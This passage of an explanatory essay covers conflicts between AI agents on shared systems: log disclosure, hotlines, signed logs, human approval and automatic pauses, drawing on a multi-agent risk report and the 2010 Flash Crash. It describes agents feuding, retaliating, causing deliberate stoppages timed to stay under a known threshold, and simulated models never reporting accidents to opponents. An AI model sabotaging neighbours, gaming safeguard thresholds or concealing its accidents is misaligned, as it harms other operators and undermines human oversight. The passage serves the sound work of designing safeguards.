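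On the shared server, the search agent might be able to prove its innocence by sharing its logs, but these could contain its customers' searches. One option is conditional disclosure, in which it shares the logs only with an agent that is bound to use them just for investigating the stoppage. If that commitment failed, the search agent couldn't take the information back. Conditional disclosure also can't help when neither side knows the truth, as when nobody has noticed the log file.

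### Hotlines, shared logs and human confirmation

A hotline lets an agent report an accident before the other side retaliates. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. But an agent may not use the hotline, and the other side may not believe its messages. In Payne's simulated crises, no model told its opponent about an accident. An agent could make its report more credible by opening its logs or paying for the damage, since an attacker would be less willing to do either.

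Independent attribution avoids relying on one side's account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) examines how organisations could arrange this. The report, prepared for Australia's industry department, offers guidance to organisations that use agents but makes no policy recommendations.

Reid and colleagues recommend different controls depending on how much authority the organisations share. A company that runs every agent in a system can change or stop all of them. Companies that share a platform need an agreement and verifiable identities for their agents. Each company signs a record of its agents' actions, and the platform combines these records in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A signature proves only that the company vouched for the record, so a false entry can still mislead everyone.

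The report also covers what happens after a mistake. Companies can agree in advance on who will settle disputes, what evidence will count and how long either side has to cancel an important deal. They can also plan a joint response to data leaks. For deals between agents, Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period in which a human can intervene. These controls work at human speed, so they suit a disputed purchase better than an exchange of blocks that takes seconds.

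Human confirmation can stop an agent from acting on a mistaken trigger, but Reid and colleagues note that it makes a system slower and harder to expand. The system's default when the human does nothing also matters. In the 2003 missile-defence accident, the system fired on a plane because its operators didn't override it. If it had needed their approval, their inattention would not have harmed the plane. But a real attack would also go unanswered if nobody approved a response in time.

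If agents send 100 approval requests an hour and a person can properly review 30, the other 70 will either wait or get a careless approval. One way to limit the delay is to require human approval only for acts that harm another party. Humans can also help after a conflict has begun, as they did when Anthropic's programming agents agreed to truces and asked them for a decision.

On the open internet, no shared authority can require any of these controls. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to organise halts across platforms. It was also unclear whether operators would have legal protection if stopping a cascade interrupted other people's business.

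### What a five-second pause did in the Flash Crash

An automatic pause is meant to interrupt a cascade moving too fast for people to stop. The best-known example comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one trader's algorithm was selling E-mini contracts, bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to a report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, quoted in *The Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts worth $1.9 billion between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. By then, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

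At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised and began to recover.

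Prices recovered after the pause, but that doesn't prove the pause caused the recovery. The system responds to extreme conditions, so it is likely to act near a low point, when prices may be about to recover anyway. In this case it acted exactly at the day's low. There is no similar crash without a pause to compare it with.

The pause may have helped by giving other traders time to notice the low prices and place orders. The recovery didn't depend on stopping the algorithm, which kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. However, the pause covered only one market. In individual shares, a second crisis began at about 2:45, and some shares traded for as little as a penny before exchanges cancelled the trades. A committee advising the regulators later said the five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another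 Flash Crash*.

Unlike the stock market, a feud between agents has no outsiders who can profit by ending the disorder. After a five-second pause on the shared server, both agents would still blame each other and could resume the feud. The pause would have to last until someone found the log file and cover every system the agents could use against each other.

### Can rivals exploit a safeguard?

Rivals that know a safeguard's threshold also know how much harm they can do without a response. If an agent ignores any stoppage shorter than 10 minutes, a rival can cause a nine-minute stoppage every day, for a total of 270 minutes in a 30-day month. States face a similar problem. Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, and scholars often cite the fighting as a case where leaders expected nuclear deterrence to keep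 a limited attack from escalating.

A running total leaves less room for exploitation. If the agent responds once a neighbour has caused 60 minutes of stoppages in a month, the rival can cause only 60 minutes without a response, instead of 270. The agent still has to distinguish deliberate stoppages from accidents, because an unlucky neighbour could reach 60 minutes too.

Another option is to drop the threshold and respond to every deliberate provocation in proportion. With a response gain of 0.8, the exchange dies out, and an attacker ends up worse off if its gain is less than 80% of the harm it causes. This deters sabotage that brings the attacker little benefit, but not an agent that takes disk space worth as much to it as to its victim. Deterring that agent requires a larger penalty, which could make retaliation escalate.

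Random investigation can deter small provocations without a response to each one. If the agent investigates one stoppage in five and penalizes a proven attacker by the equivalent of 50 minutes, a nine-minute provocation carries an average penalty of 10 minutes. This requires investigators who can prove intent and an attacker that will accept the penalty without retaliating.

Keeping the threshold secret also makes it harder to exploit. For this reason, Reid and colleagues say that the triggers for automatic pauses on shared resources have to be hidden from participants. Secrecy suits a pause better than a threat of retaliation, because a pause can work without anyone knowing its trigger in advance. Neighbours who don't know what will trigger retaliation may provoke it by accident.

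A threshold may be worth having even if rivals exploit it fully. With the running total, the agent can lose up to 60 minutes a month to deliberate provocations. If responding to every small stoppage would start one mistaken feud a month, and the agent would lose 100 minutes to each feud, it loses less time by tolerating the provocations. If such a feud would happen only once a year, the agent could lose up to 720 minutes a year to provocations to avoid losing 100 to the feud.
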